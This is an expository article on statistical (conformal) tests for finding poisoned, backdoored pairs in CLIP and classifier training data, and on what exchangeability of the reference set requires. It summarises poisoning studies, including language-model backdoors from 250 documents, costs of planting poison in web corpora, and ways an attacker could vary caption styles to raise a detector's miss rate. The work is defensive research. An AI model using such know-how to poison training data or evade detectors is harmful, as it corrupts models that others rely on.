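# Conformal tests for poisoned training data, and what exchangeability requires of the reference set

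## Poisoned training pairs and the conformal p-value

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker inserts or alters some training examples so that a model trained on them behaves, in some respect, as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model works normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. One defence is to look for the poisoned examples in the training data. Conformal tests are statistical tests that do this by comparing each suspect example with a reference set of examples whose status the defender takes as known. Under a condition on that set, they limit how often one kind of mistake happens.

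The running example is a CLIP-style model, which learns from images paired with captions, mostly scraped from the web. It has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training adjusts both networks so that the embeddings of an image and its own caption point in nearly the same direction, while those of mismatched images and captions do not.

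*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the attack with a picture of a deer captioned "A deer with a white background". The attacker adds a small visual trigger to the image and changes the caption to "An image of cat", because cat is the attacker's target class. The altered image and caption form a poisoned pair, while a pair that no attacker has altered is called a clean pair. To plant a backdoor, the attacker makes many poisoned pairs from different images, such as a deer, a lorry and a beach. These pairs have only the trigger and the mention of a cat in common, so training associates the two. After training, the model places any image with the trigger near "cat" in the embedding space, whatever the image shows. The trigger can be inconspicuous. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) lists tiny patches,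 blended patterns, natural textures and written text among its possible forms.

### How few poisoned examples suffice

*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports the early measurements for this kind of model. Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, which has 3 million captioned web images, and added pictures with a small checkerboard patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, or one in ten thousand, the backdoor succeeded 50 percent of the time. Earlier attacks that left the labels correct had needed about 1 percent of the training data to backdoor ordinary image classifiers. Carlini and Terzis also tried targeted poisoning, which uses no trigger and aims to have one particular image misclassified. With three poisoned pairs out of 3 million, it succeeded 40 percent of the time.

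A model can reconcile a deer with a cat caption by moving either the picture's embedding or the caption's, a complication that ordinary classifiers do not present. The attacker needs the image encoder to change, so Carlini and Terzis varied the captions, since moving one image feature is easier for the model than moving a whole set of sentences. More recent work attacks through the text. Web platforms often crop and compress images, which can damage a trigger, but captions usually survive intact. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) reports success rates of up to 95.83 percent for targeted poisoning and 98.68 percent for backdoors planted through captions.

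In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They tried to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger string. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, so the attack worked just as well with a share about twenty times smaller. Souly and colleagues found the same dependence on the count in fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the result as one about simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes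 behaviour, and whether the number stays near 250 for subtler ones is an open question. A later fine-tuning result points the same way. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), where the trigger is the length of the input, 90 poisoned samples gave an average success rate of about 91 percent on the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-4B.

An attacker must also get the examples into someone else's training data, which is apparently feasible. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that text planted on a web page ends up in a training corpus. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4 percent had comment sections; about 72 percent of simulated comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13 percent chance per page, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the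 corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages, which is within reach of automated commenting. Image collections can be cheaper to attack because many are lists of links, and whoever buys an expired web domain controls what later downloaders receive from it. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the cost of poisoning 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million image-text pairs, at about $60.

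*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a theoretical account of why a little poison can have a large effect while barely changing accuracy. It solves a very small model exactly, a single neuron with a quadratic term, trained on two overlapping clouds of points, with a fraction π of one class shifted by a trigger and relabelled. If the model's features stay fixed during training, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate grows as π to the power −1/2, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the model learns its features, the exponent is −1/4 and the trigger need only be about three times as strong. In both cases the change in accuracy on clean inputs is of order π², which is too small for a defender monitoring clean accuracy to notice when π is small. The model is much simpler than CLIP, but the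 paper's experiments with networks on three standard image sets show the same ordering.

### What a hand-set threshold leaves open

When a deer is captioned as a cat, the image and caption embeddings should point in different directions, so the defender can compute the cosine similarity for each pair and discard those where it is low. Chen and colleagues identify two weaknesses in existing detectors of this kind.

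One problem is that many clean pairs match no better than poisoned ones, because web captions are often loose. Detectors that use training loss, the error a model still makes on an example after learning, have the same problem. Models usually learn the trigger shortcut quickly, so poisoned examples tend to have low loss, but *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some clean examples have losses just as low and that no fixed cut-off separates the two precisely.

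The other weakness is that the cut-off alone does not show how many clean pairs will be discarded by mistake. If the defender discards every pair with a similarity below 0.2, the share of clean pairs lost depends on how similarity is distributed among the clean pairs in that dataset under that encoder. A different encoder may shift all the similarities by 0.05 without reordering the pairs, and greatly change the number of clean pairs discarded. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes this as a general problem with anomaly detectors, which rank examples well but leave the user unable to say how often a given threshold flags a normal example by mistake.

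Calibration can repair the second weakness. It does nothing about overlap, which is a property of the score.

### Ranking against a reference set

A conformal test judges whether an example's score is large by comparing it with the scores of known examples. The score can be any number a detector gives an example, as long as a larger score means a worse fit with the known examples. For the deer, one minus the cosine similarity will do. The known examples form the reference set, and the defender assumes that they satisfy the hypothesis under test.

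Take 19 image-caption pairs that the defender accepts as clean, and score each of them. Say the scores run from 0.66 to 0.81. Now score the suspect pair with the same rule, and suppose it gets 0.86, more than any of the 19. The conformal p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{reference scores at least as large as the test score}\}}{n + 1},$$

where n is the size of the reference set. No reference score reaches 0.86, so p = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 1/20, or 0.05. Had the suspect pair scored 0.78, with three reference scores at or above that, p would have been 4/20. A small p-value means that few clean pairs look as odd as this one.

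Why does 1/20 deserve the name of a probability? Suppose that the suspect pair is in fact clean, and that the 20 pairs are exchangeable, which means that their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering (what this demands in practice is the matter of the next section). Line up the 20 scores from largest to smallest and assume for the moment that no two are equal. Nothing distinguishes the suspect pair from the other 19, so it is equally likely to occupy any of the 20 places. It comes first with probability 1/20, and it is among the first k with probability k/20. Its p-value is simply its place divided by 20. Hence the chance that p is at most k/20 is exactly k/20. For a cut-off t between two of these values the chance is a little below t: with t = 0.07 the only p-value that qualifies is 0.05, and that one occurs with probability 0.05. In general

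$$\Pr(p \le t) \le t \quad \text{for every } t \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Ties between scores don't invalidate the p-value. If we break ties at random, the argument holds for the resulting ranking. The actual p-value counts every reference score tied with the suspect pair's, so it is never smaller than the p-value from that ranking. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives the formal result that, without ties, the p-value of a point that belongs with the reference data is uniformly distributed over 1/(n+1), 2/(n+1), ..., 1.

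The 1 in the numerator counts the suspect pair itself, which is one of the 20. If the defender left it out and divided by 19, the deer would get p = 0. A clean pair should never get a p-value of zero, but with this formula one in twenty would.

However strange the suspect pair is, p can never fall below 1/(n+1). With 19 reference pairs, the smallest possible p is 0.05, so a defender who flags only at p ≤ 0.01 will flag nothing. That cut-off requires at least 99 reference pairs, and a cut-off of 0.001 requires at least 999. The size of the reference set becomes a practical constraint when millions of pairs are under test, because the cut-offs then have to be very small.

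The p-value is valid because of the ranking, whatever the score measures, but the test's power to find poisoned pairs depends on the score. Random scores with a cut-off of 0.05 would flag 5 percent of the clean pairs, as promised, but also only 5 percent of the poisoned ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) makes the corresponding point about prediction sets, the better-known use of the same ranking idea. It explains that the guarantee holds for any score function, but that the choice of score is still the most important decision because a poor one gives useless answers.

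The probability above is taken over the draw of the reference pairs as well as the suspect pair. Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee is therefore an average over reference sets, and that an unlucky set can do systematically worse. This matters because nearly everyone has only one reference set. With 19 independent reference pairs and a cut-off of 0.05, the test flags any pair that scores above all 19. Averaged over many reference sets, it flags 5 percent of clean pairs. But if all 19 come from the lower nine tenths of clean scores, which has probability 0.9 to the power 19, or about 13.5 percent, it flags more than 10 percent of clean pairs. The share of clean pairs flagged varies less between larger reference sets.

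### Three error rates

There are several ways to measure how often a detector is wrong, and they can give enormously different results on the same data. Suppose a defender tests 20,000 pairs, of which 100 are poisoned. These counts are invented, but the 0.5 percent poisoning rate is the one Chen and colleagues use in their experiments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pairs | 995 | 18,905 | 19,900 |
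| Poisoned pairs | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| All pairs | 1,085 | 18,915 | 20,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of clean pairs that the detector flags, here 995 of 19,900, or 5 percent. The miss rate is the share of poisoned pairs that it fails to flag, here 10 of 100, or 10 percent. Of the 1,085 flagged pairs, 995 are clean, which is 92 percent, so someone who inspects the flagged pairs by hand will spend nearly all their time on clean ones. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of flagged pairs that are clean, averaged over repetitions of the whole procedure, with the share set to zero when the detector flags nothing. It is high in this example because poison is rare, so 5 percent of the 19,900 clean pairs is far more than 90 percent of the 100 poisoned ones. Limiting the false-positive rate therefore does not limit the FDR, which requires a further rule for choosing the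 cut-off.

The null hypothesis can be that a pair is clean (the clean null) or that it is poisoned (the poisoned null). Rejecting the clean null flags the pair, and the guarantee limits the false-positive rate. Rejecting the poisoned null clears the pair, and the guarantee limits the miss rate. Chen and colleagues test the poisoned null against a reference set of suspected poison. At a cut-off of 0.05, a valid test of this null would clear, on average, at most 5 of the 100 poisoned pairs in the table. The number of clean pairs it flagged would depend entirely on how well the score separates the two groups.

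## What exchangeability requires of the reference set and the score

The argument for the p-value of 1/20 rested on the claim that nothing distinguishes a clean suspect pair from the 19 reference pairs. Exchangeability makes that claim exact. Random variables Z₁, ..., Zₘ are exchangeable if

$$(Z_1,\ldots,Z_m)\ \overset{d}{=}\ (Z_{\sigma(1)},\ldots,Z_{\sigma(m)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma \text{ of } 1,\ldots,m,$$

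where the sign in the middle means that the two lists have the same joint distribution. It follows, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, that each of the 20 scores is equally likely to be the suspect pair's, whatever their values happen to be.

The p-value depends on the pairs only through their scores, so it is enough for the scores to be exchangeable. To justify this, defenders usually argue first that the pairs are exchangeable, and then that the scoring rule preserves exchangeability. Either step can fail even if the other holds.

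### Independence, identical distribution and resemblance

Exchangeable variables need not be independent. Angelopoulos and colleagues give an example with two variables that each take the value 0 or 1. The outcomes (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each. The variables are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged. But they are dependent, because if the first is 0, the second is 1 with probability 3/4 rather than 1/2. Similarly, if a defender shuffles 1,000 clean pairs and deals out 19 as the reference set and one as the test pair, the 20 pairs are exchangeable but dependent, because no pair can turn up twice. Independent pairs, in turn, need not be exchangeable, and they generally aren't if 19 come from a stock-photo site and one comes from a discussion forum.

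Identical distribution is necessary for exchangeability but not sufficient. Suppose a faulty scrape fills the reference set with 19 copies of one clean pair, drawn at random from the same population as the suspect pair. Each of the 20 pairs then has the same distribution. But the 19 reference scores are equal, so half the time (ignoring ties) a clean suspect pair outscores all of them and gets p = 0.05. The duplicates break exchangeability because they are confined to the reference set. They would be harmless if the defender dealt the reference and test pairs at random from one pile that contained them. Hennhöfer and colleagues mention data collected over time or across space as common violations, since the order or location of an observation then carries information about its value.

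A general resemblance between the reference scores and the scores of clean test pairs is an even weaker condition. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same mean, but the standard deviation is 20 percent larger for the clean test pairs. Histograms of the two sets would look much alike. With a very large reference set, a cut-off of 0.05 flags 8.5 percent of the clean test pairs, a cut-off of 0.01 flags 2.6 percent, and a cut-off of 0.001 flags 0.5 percent, five times the intended rate. Small cut-offs depend on the tails of the distributions, where a general resemblance is least informative.

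### Four conditions

For a defender with a reference set and a scoring rule, exchangeability comes down to four conditions:

1. Under the hypothesis tested, the reference examples and the test example come from the same population.
2. Nothing related to the score influenced which examples entered the reference set.
3. The scoring rule treats reference and test examples alike.
4. Reference and test examples had the same part in training any model behind the score.

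Under the clean null, the population is the clean part of the dataset under test, including loose captions, product photographs and cartoons in whatever proportions they came from the web. A reference set of carefully edited captions comes from a different population, even if every pair in it is clean. Matching the population controls the false-positive rate only on average across it. Suppose cartoons make up 4 percent of the clean pairs and all score higher than any photograph. With a large reference set from the same population, a cut-off of 0.05 flags every clean cartoon and about 1 percent of the photographs, so the overall false-positive rate is 5 percent. A defender who needs to keep the cartoons could rank them only against other cartoons, provided the reference set has enough of them.

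Selecting reference pairs by score can raise the false-positive rate even when every pair is clean. Suppose the defender starts with 20 clean pairs, discards the one with the highest score because it looks odd, and uses the other 19 as the reference set. A clean suspect pair now gets p = 0.05 whenever its score is the highest or second highest among all 21 pairs. This has probability 2/21, or 9.5 percent, almost double the 5 percent rate without the discard. If the defender starts with 38 clean pairs and keeps the 19 with the lowest scores, the rate is 20/39, or 51 percent.

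Checking pairs by hand may have the same effect as trimming by score, which few defenders would do on purpose. A reviewer who has to certify pairs as clean will probably pass the ones where caption and image match well and set the doubtful ones aside. If the score is one minus the cosine similarity, the reviewer has selected on something very close to the score. Choosing pairs at random is safe, and so is choosing them by an unrelated feature such as the last digit of a file number. Whether the choice is related to the score matters a great deal for CASCADE, the detector that Chen and colleagues propose, because its reference set consists of the pairs whose images and captions agree least by its own measure.

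The scoring rule may learn from the test example, provided that it learns from the reference examples in the same way. Angelopoulos and colleagues write s(z; D) for the score of example z under a rule fitted to the dataset D, and require only that reordering D leaves the score unchanged. If D contains all the reference examples and the test example, then exchangeable examples always give exchangeable scores.

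Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) use this freedom in *Adaptive Novelty Detection with False Discovery Rate Guarantee*. Their method, AdaDetect, looks for unusual examples in a mixed sample, given a separate set of typical ones. It splits the typical examples into two parts and trains a classifier to distinguish the first part from a pool containing the second part and the whole mixed sample. The second part serves as the reference set, and an example's score is the classifier's estimate of the probability that it belongs to the pool. In one demonstration, the typical examples are handwritten 4s and the mixed sample contains 4s and 9s. The 9s occur only in the pool, so a good classifier gives them high scores. It has no way to treat the reference 4s differently from the 4s under test, because both are in the pool under the same label and in no particular order. Formally, permuting the members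 of the pool must not change the score function. A poison detector built this way could learn from the suspect data what the poison looks like and still keep its guarantee for clean pairs.

Training history matters because models tend to fit their own training examples better than new ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues use this to explain why a threshold set on training examples is usually too low. If the 19 reference pairs helped to train the encoder and the suspect pair did not, a clean suspect pair will tend to look odd. If only the suspect pair was in the training data, it will tend to look more ordinary than it should. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a preliminary model on the suspect images and set the threshold on clean images outside that training set, so exchangeability may fail for their detector too.

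The usual precaution is to keep both the reference and test examples out of training. Bates and colleagues fit the detector to one half of their clean data and use the other half as the reference set, and the detector isn't trained on the test examples either. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it is enough for the reference and test examples to be exchangeable given the training data, so the training data don't have to be independent of the rest. This condition holds if the training, reference and test examples are jointly exchangeable. A public CLIP encoder makes the condition harder to check. If the suspect pairs come from the web, the encoder may have been trained on some of them, but it cannot have been trained on a reference set that the defender photographed last week.

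### Leave-one-out scoring with two reference captions

CASCADE tests the poisoned null, and its score for a caption is one minus the average cosine similarity to the reference captions. Chen and colleagues leave out each reference caption's comparison with itself, which would add a perfect match to its average. With q reference captions, each reference caption's score is therefore an average over the other q − 1, while the test caption's score is an average over all q. In their proof, they assume that all the poisoned pairs are independent draws from one distribution, and conclude that the scores are exchangeable. That conclusion doesn't follow with this scoring rule, as an example with just two reference captions can show.

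A and B are the reference captions, C is the test caption, and s(A,B) is the similarity of A and B. The middle column gives the leave-one-out scores, and the right column gives a symmetric alternative.

| Caption | Leave-one-out score | Score against all the others |
|---|---|---|
| A (reference) | 1 − s(A,B) | 1 − [s(A,B) + s(A,C)]/2 |
| B (reference) | 1 − s(A,B) | 1 − [s(A,B) + s(B,C)]/2 |
| C (test) | 1 − [s(A,C) + s(B,C)]/2 | 1 − [s(A,C) + s(B,C)]/2 |

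Under leave-one-out scoring, A and B always tie, so the p-value of C can only be 1/3 or 1. It is 1/3 when C has the highest score, that is, when s(A,B) is larger than the average of s(A,C) and s(B,C).

Suppose the three similarities behave like independent draws from one continuous, symmetric distribution, which is nearly true of captions whose embeddings point in random directions in a high-dimensional space. The difference between s(A,B) and the average of the other two is then symmetric around zero, so it is positive half the time. Hence p = 1/3 with probability 1/2, although a valid p-value would be that small at most a third of the time. The scores are not exchangeable even though the captions are, because A and B are both scored on the similarity between them, while C's score averages the other two similarities. A defender who clears pairs at p ≤ 1/3 would clear half of the poisoned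 pairs.

### Two repairs and a weaker guarantee

One repair is to score every caption against all the others, including the test caption, as in the right-hand column. C then has the highest score exactly when s(A,B) is the largest of the three similarities, which by symmetry has probability 1/3. For CASCADE's score, this repair takes little extra computation. For each reference caption, the defender stores the sum of its similarities to the other reference captions, then adds its similarity to the test caption, which is already needed to score the test caption. With a score that comes from a trained model, the same repair can mean retraining the model for every test example. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this repair full conformal prediction.

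The other repair is to split the reference captions into a comparison set and a smaller reference set. The defender scores every remaining reference caption and every test caption against the same comparison set, so no caption has to be left out. Bates and colleagues use this split approach with trained detectors, and it needs no retraining. However, the smaller reference set makes the p-values coarser. If 1,000 captions are split evenly, the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/1,001 to 1/501.

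A defender who keeps leaving captions out can still get a weaker guarantee. The defender sets aside each reference caption in turn and scores both it and the test caption against the remaining q − 1. The defender then counts the reference captions that score at least as high as the test caption in their own comparison, adds 1, and divides by q + 1. The jackknife+, a leave-one-out method for prediction intervals, is based on the same comparison. Unlike CASCADE's rule, this method scores both captions in each comparison against the same q − 1 captions.

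A counting argument bounds the error. Think of the q + 1 captions as players in a tournament in which everyone plays everyone else once. To decide a match between two captions, score both against the other q − 1; the higher score wins, and after a tie neither has won. The test caption gets p ≤ k/(q + 1) exactly when it fails to win at most k − 1 of its matches. Let m be the number of captions with a record that good. They play m(m − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and every match leaves at least one of its two players without a win. Between them they have at most m(k − 1) such failures, so m(m − 1)/2 ≤ m(k − 1), and therefore m ≤ 2k − 1. If all the captions are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be among these m. It follows that

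$$\Pr\left(p \le \frac{k}{q+1}\right) \le \frac{2k-1}{q+1}.$$

With 99 reference captions and a cut-off of 0.05, k is 5 and the bound is 9 percent, a little under twice the cut-off. When the cut-off is the smallest possible p-value, k is 1 and the bound equals the cut-off. With the two captions A and B, the bound is 1/3, as it should be. Angelopoulos and colleagues use a tournament lemma to analyze cross-conformal prediction, a related method that leaves out groups of examples instead of single ones.

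This bound does not cover CASCADE, which scores the test caption against all q reference captions. Hennhöfer and colleagues note that leave-one-out variants without the "+" also rely on stability, which roughly means that removing one example hardly changes the score. When the score is an average cosine similarity, removing one of q captions shifts it by at most 2/q, or 0.002 when q is 1,000. So leave-one-out scoring is probably a minor problem for CASCADE with a large reference set, unless the poisoned captions are so alike that their scores differ by no more than that shift. Since the symmetric score adds almost no computation, there is little reason not to use it.

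### Who controls the null distribution

Under the clean null, the guarantee covers only clean pairs, so the clean pairs under test must be exchangeable with the reference set, but the poisoned pairs can be anything. For many simultaneous tests, *The Randomized BH* (Deng and Fu, 2026) requires the scores of the test examples that satisfy the null to be exchangeable with the reference scores, conditional on the scores of the test examples that don't. The conditioning matters for guarantees about all the tests jointly. Ordinary exchangeability is enough for the false-positive rate of a single clean pair.

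An attacker can therefore write poisoned pairs in any style and any mixture without raising the false-positive rate, as long as the poison reaches neither the reference set nor the scoring rule. The attacker could still raise the rate by choosing which clean pairs to replace. For example, replacing only the most ordinary ones would mean that a larger share of the remaining clean pairs look odd.

The effect of this is small. Suppose the dataset has N clean pairs before the attack, all exchangeable with the reference pairs, and that the attacker replaces a share r of them. Let F be the number of the original N pairs with p-values at or below the cut-off t. Each has probability at most t of being one of these, so the expected value of F is at most tN. The attack doesn't change the p-values of the pairs that stay, because their scores and the reference scores are the same as before. At most F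 of the surviving clean pairs can therefore be false positives, and there are (1 − r)N survivors. This gives

$$\text{average false-positive rate} \;\le\; \frac{tN}{(1-r)N} \;=\; \frac{t}{1-r}.$$

The attacker gets the full factor of 1/(1 − r) by replacing only pairs that the test would not have flagged. At the 0.5 percent poisoning rate in Chen and colleagues' experiments, that raises a 5 percent false-positive rate to about 5.03 percent. Replacing a tenth of the dataset could raise it only to 5.6 percent. Adding pairs while leaving the clean ones in place does not raise it at all. These rates are averages over reference sets, but the same counting argument applies to any particular reference set. If one set happens to give a false-positive rate of 8 percent before the attack, the attacker can raise it to at most 8/(1 − r) percent.

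Trimming the reference set raises the rate of flagged clean pairs much more than trimming the test data does. If someone removes the highest-scoring share r of clean pairs from a large reference set, a cut-off of t flags a share r + (1 − r)t of clean pairs. With r = 0.005 and t = 0.001, that is about 0.6 percent, six times the guaranteed rate of 0.1 percent. Removing the same share from the test data multiplies the rate by at most 1.005. The defender therefore has more reason to guard the reference set than to worry about which clean pairs the attacker overwrote. The scoring rule also needs guarding, because if the defender trains the scoring model on the poisoned dataset, the attack can change the scores of clean pairs, and the derivation above no longer applies.

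The attacker has a much stronger position under the poisoned null, because the limit on the miss rate requires the poisoned pairs under test to be exchangeable with those in the reference set, and the attacker wrote both. In the attacks that Chen and colleagues consider, the attacker takes template sentences and replaces their nouns with the target class, while the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target. The resulting captions are very similar, so a single poisoned distribution is a plausible model of those attacks. Chen and colleagues describe exchangeability as an idealised condition and rely on experiments to show that it is close enough to holding. But another attacker could use several sets of templates, which could break the assumption.

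Suppose the attacker writes a share h of the captions in another style, that none of these are in the reference set, and that they all score higher than every reference caption. A test with cut-off ε, otherwise valid, clears all of them if the reference set is large enough to reach that cut-off. It also clears up to a share ε of the rest. The miss rate can then reach

$$h + (1-h)\,\varepsilon.$$

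With h = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 14.5 percent. The 1/(1 − r) bound has no counterpart here. The share r is small because an attacker usually controls little of the dataset, but h is a share of the attacker's own material, so the attacker can make it as large as they like.

A reference set that contained both styles in the right proportions would restore exchangeability, and the miss rate would again be at most ε on average, but the misses would still be concentrated in one style. If a tenth of the poison is in the odd style and scores above the rest, a cut-off of 0.05 clears about half of that tenth and almost none of the remainder. The right proportions are also difficult to get when the defender has to find the examples first. Marandon and colleagues raise a similar concern about novelty detection, where labelled novelties may behave differently from the ones in the sample under test.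 They give this as the reason Bates and colleagues fit their detectors only to typical examples.

A backdoor needs captions that consistently refer to the same target, which limits the subject of the attacker's captions much more than their wording. Carlini and Terzis varied their captions to make the backdoor easier to learn, so a capable attacker has a reason to avoid uniform captions even when no detector is in use.

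The attacker also decides how many poisoned pairs to insert, and the test limits only the share of them that it misses. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, a dataset of 3 million pairs contains 15,000 poisoned ones. A valid test with a cut-off of 0.05 may miss 750 of these on average, more than twice the 300 that Carlini and Terzis used.

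## Testing against clean data

RPP tests the null hypothesis that an image is clean. Lin and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) designed it for labelled images rather than image-caption pairs, so the attacker usually changes an image's label. The defender has the suspect dataset and a small reference set of images known to be clean, and wants to remove the poisoned images before training the final model.

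### How RPP scores an image

The defender first trains a preliminary classifier on the suspect dataset, including whatever poison it contains. For an image x, this classifier outputs a list of class probabilities p(x). The defender then adds random Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ, to the pixels and measures how far the probabilities move:

$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\, \max_k \left| p_k(x) - p_k(x+\varepsilon) \right|.$$

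Here k runs over the classes, and the expectation is over the noise. In practice, Lin and colleagues average over three noisy copies. Suppose the classifier gives a clean picture of a deer a probability of 0.95 for "deer", and the three noisy copies get 0.55, 0.25 and 0.80. If no other class changes by more, the largest changes are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.15, so the average shift is about 0.42. A picture with the trigger might start at 0.99 for "cat" and stay above 0.95 in every copy, giving an average shift of about 0.02.

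A small shift is suspicious, so the score is minus the shift, which fits the convention that a larger score means a worse fit with the reference set. The defender computes the shift of each of the n reference images and uses the ⌈α(n+1)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where α is the intended false-positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. RPP flags every suspect image whose shift is no larger than the threshold. Most of the experiments use n = 100 and α = 0.05, so the threshold is the sixth smallest reference shift. Ignoring ties, flagging an image is then the same as rejecting the clean null at p ≤ 6/101.

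### Why triggered images are stable

Attackers want triggers that survive blurring, compression and other small changes. Training helps make triggers robust in this way, because the same trigger appears in many different images, always with the target label. A clean image of a deer has no such feature, so the classifier relies on many weaker cues, which noise disturbs more easily.

Lin and colleagues measured this stability for BadNets, an attack that stamps a small fixed pattern on the image. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The preliminary model still put 77.4 percent of triggered images in the target class with noise of σ = 1.0, and 68.3 percent with σ = 1.5. RPP can tolerate some departures from the target class because one departure in three copies gives an average shift of about 0.33, below the thresholds of around 0.5 that Lin and colleagues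 report on balanced data.

Stability is a less specific sign of poison when one class dominates the dataset. In the most unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 tested, the attacker's target class is 200 times as large as each of the other nine and makes up about 96 percent of the images. At σ = 1.0, 97.5 percent of triggered images stay in the target class, but this is probably due in part to the model's general bias towards the largest class, which also makes clean images of that class stable. The threshold falls to about 0.001, and the shifts of clean and poisoned images overlap.

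A test of the clean null puts no limit on the miss rate. Lin and colleagues try to supply one with a separate theorem, according to which RPP is guaranteed to detect a triggered image if the trigger δ is large enough:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar p)\right).$$

Here p is the model's probability for the target class on the triggered image, p̄ is an upper limit on the probability that the model classifies a noisy copy of the original image as that class, ζ is an upper limit on the triggered image's shift, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Lin and colleagues set ζ to the detection threshold.

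The proof does not establish this guarantee. It derives a lower limit on the triggered image's shift, then shows that if the shift is at most ζ, the trigger must be at least as large as the formula requires. The guarantee needs the converse, that a trigger this large keeps the shift at or below ζ, and a lower limit on the shift cannot show that. The evidence that RPP finds poison is therefore experimental.

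### The false-positive bound and its proof

RPP flags a clean test image when its shift takes one of the first six of the 101 places in the ranking. If the image is exchangeable with the 100 reference images, this has probability 6/101, or 5.9 percent. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{RPP flags a clean image}) = \frac{\lceil \alpha(n+1)\rceil}{n+1} \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The extra 1/(n+1) comes from rounding up. A defender who rounded down would use the fifth smallest shift and get a rate of 5/101, just under 5 percent.

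This bound on the false-positive rate is correct, but a companion theorem in the paper contradicts it. Under that theorem, a clean image passes with probability at least 1 − α + 1/(n+1), which is 96 percent here. But a clean image passes in only 95 of the 101 places, or 94.1 percent of the time. The theorem's proof counts one place too many and then rounds in the wrong direction.

Lin and colleagues state that bound conditional on the reference set, which would mean it holds for every set a defender might have. Their argument supports only the usual guarantee, which is an average over reference sets. Once the reference set is fixed, so is the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that fall at or below it.

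The next lines of the same proof confirm this. They use a result from *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) to show that the false-positive rate for a fixed reference set follows a Beta distribution. For n = 100 and α = 0.05, this is Beta(6, 95), with a mean of 5.9 percent. The rate exceeds the supposed upper limit of 6.0 percent for about 44 percent of reference sets, and it exceeds roughly 10 percent for one in twenty. The proof does establish that the probability of a rate noticeably above α goes to zero as the reference set grows. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) also describes the corresponding property of prediction sets as a high-probability statement.

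Lin and colleagues check the bound on CIFAR-10 in an appendix to the RPP paper. They set aside 1,000 clean images, drew 100 of them at random as the reference set, measured the false-positive rate on the other 900, and repeated this 300 times. The 95th percentile they report ranges from 4.0 to 5.5 percent across five degrees of class imbalance. These figures cannot be right as described. When one pool is split at random, the distribution of the false-positive rate follows from counting alone, whatever the images are, and its 95th percentile is about 10 percent. The reported figures look more like typical rates than 95th percentiles.

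### Results under class imbalance

Lin and colleagues tested RPP on five image sets (MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet10) against ten attacks, and compared it with twelve other detectors. They focused mainly on unbalanced data, which they found easier to backdoor. On an unbalanced version of MNIST, poisoning 0.3 percent of the images gave an attack success rate above 95 percent.

The table gives averages over the ten attacks on CIFAR-10, calculated from the paper's results for 100 reference images and α = 0.05. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest.

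| Imbalance ratio | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Range across attacks, clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9% | 9.1% | 3.2–19.6% |
| 2 | 91.2% | 10.8% | 3.2–24.7% |
| 10 | 86.1% | 10.8% | 3.2–20.1% |
| 100 | 71.3% | 13.2% | 3.4–24.9% |
| 200 | 59.2% | 13.0% | 3.8–23.3% |

RPP misses about 5 percent of the poison on balanced data and 41 percent at the highest imbalance ratio. Most of the other detectors deteriorate much more. Activation clustering, which looks for separate groups in a network's internal representations of each class, finds 97.8 percent of BadNets images in the balanced dataset and none at ratio 200, where RPP finds 83.3 percent. Many of these detectors rely on class-level statistics, which become unreliable when nine of the ten classes are tiny. RPP has no such lead on balanced data, where TED, which follows an image's representation through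 the layers of the network, catches every BadNets image with 2.9 percent false positives, while RPP catches 98.5 percent with 5.9 percent false positives.

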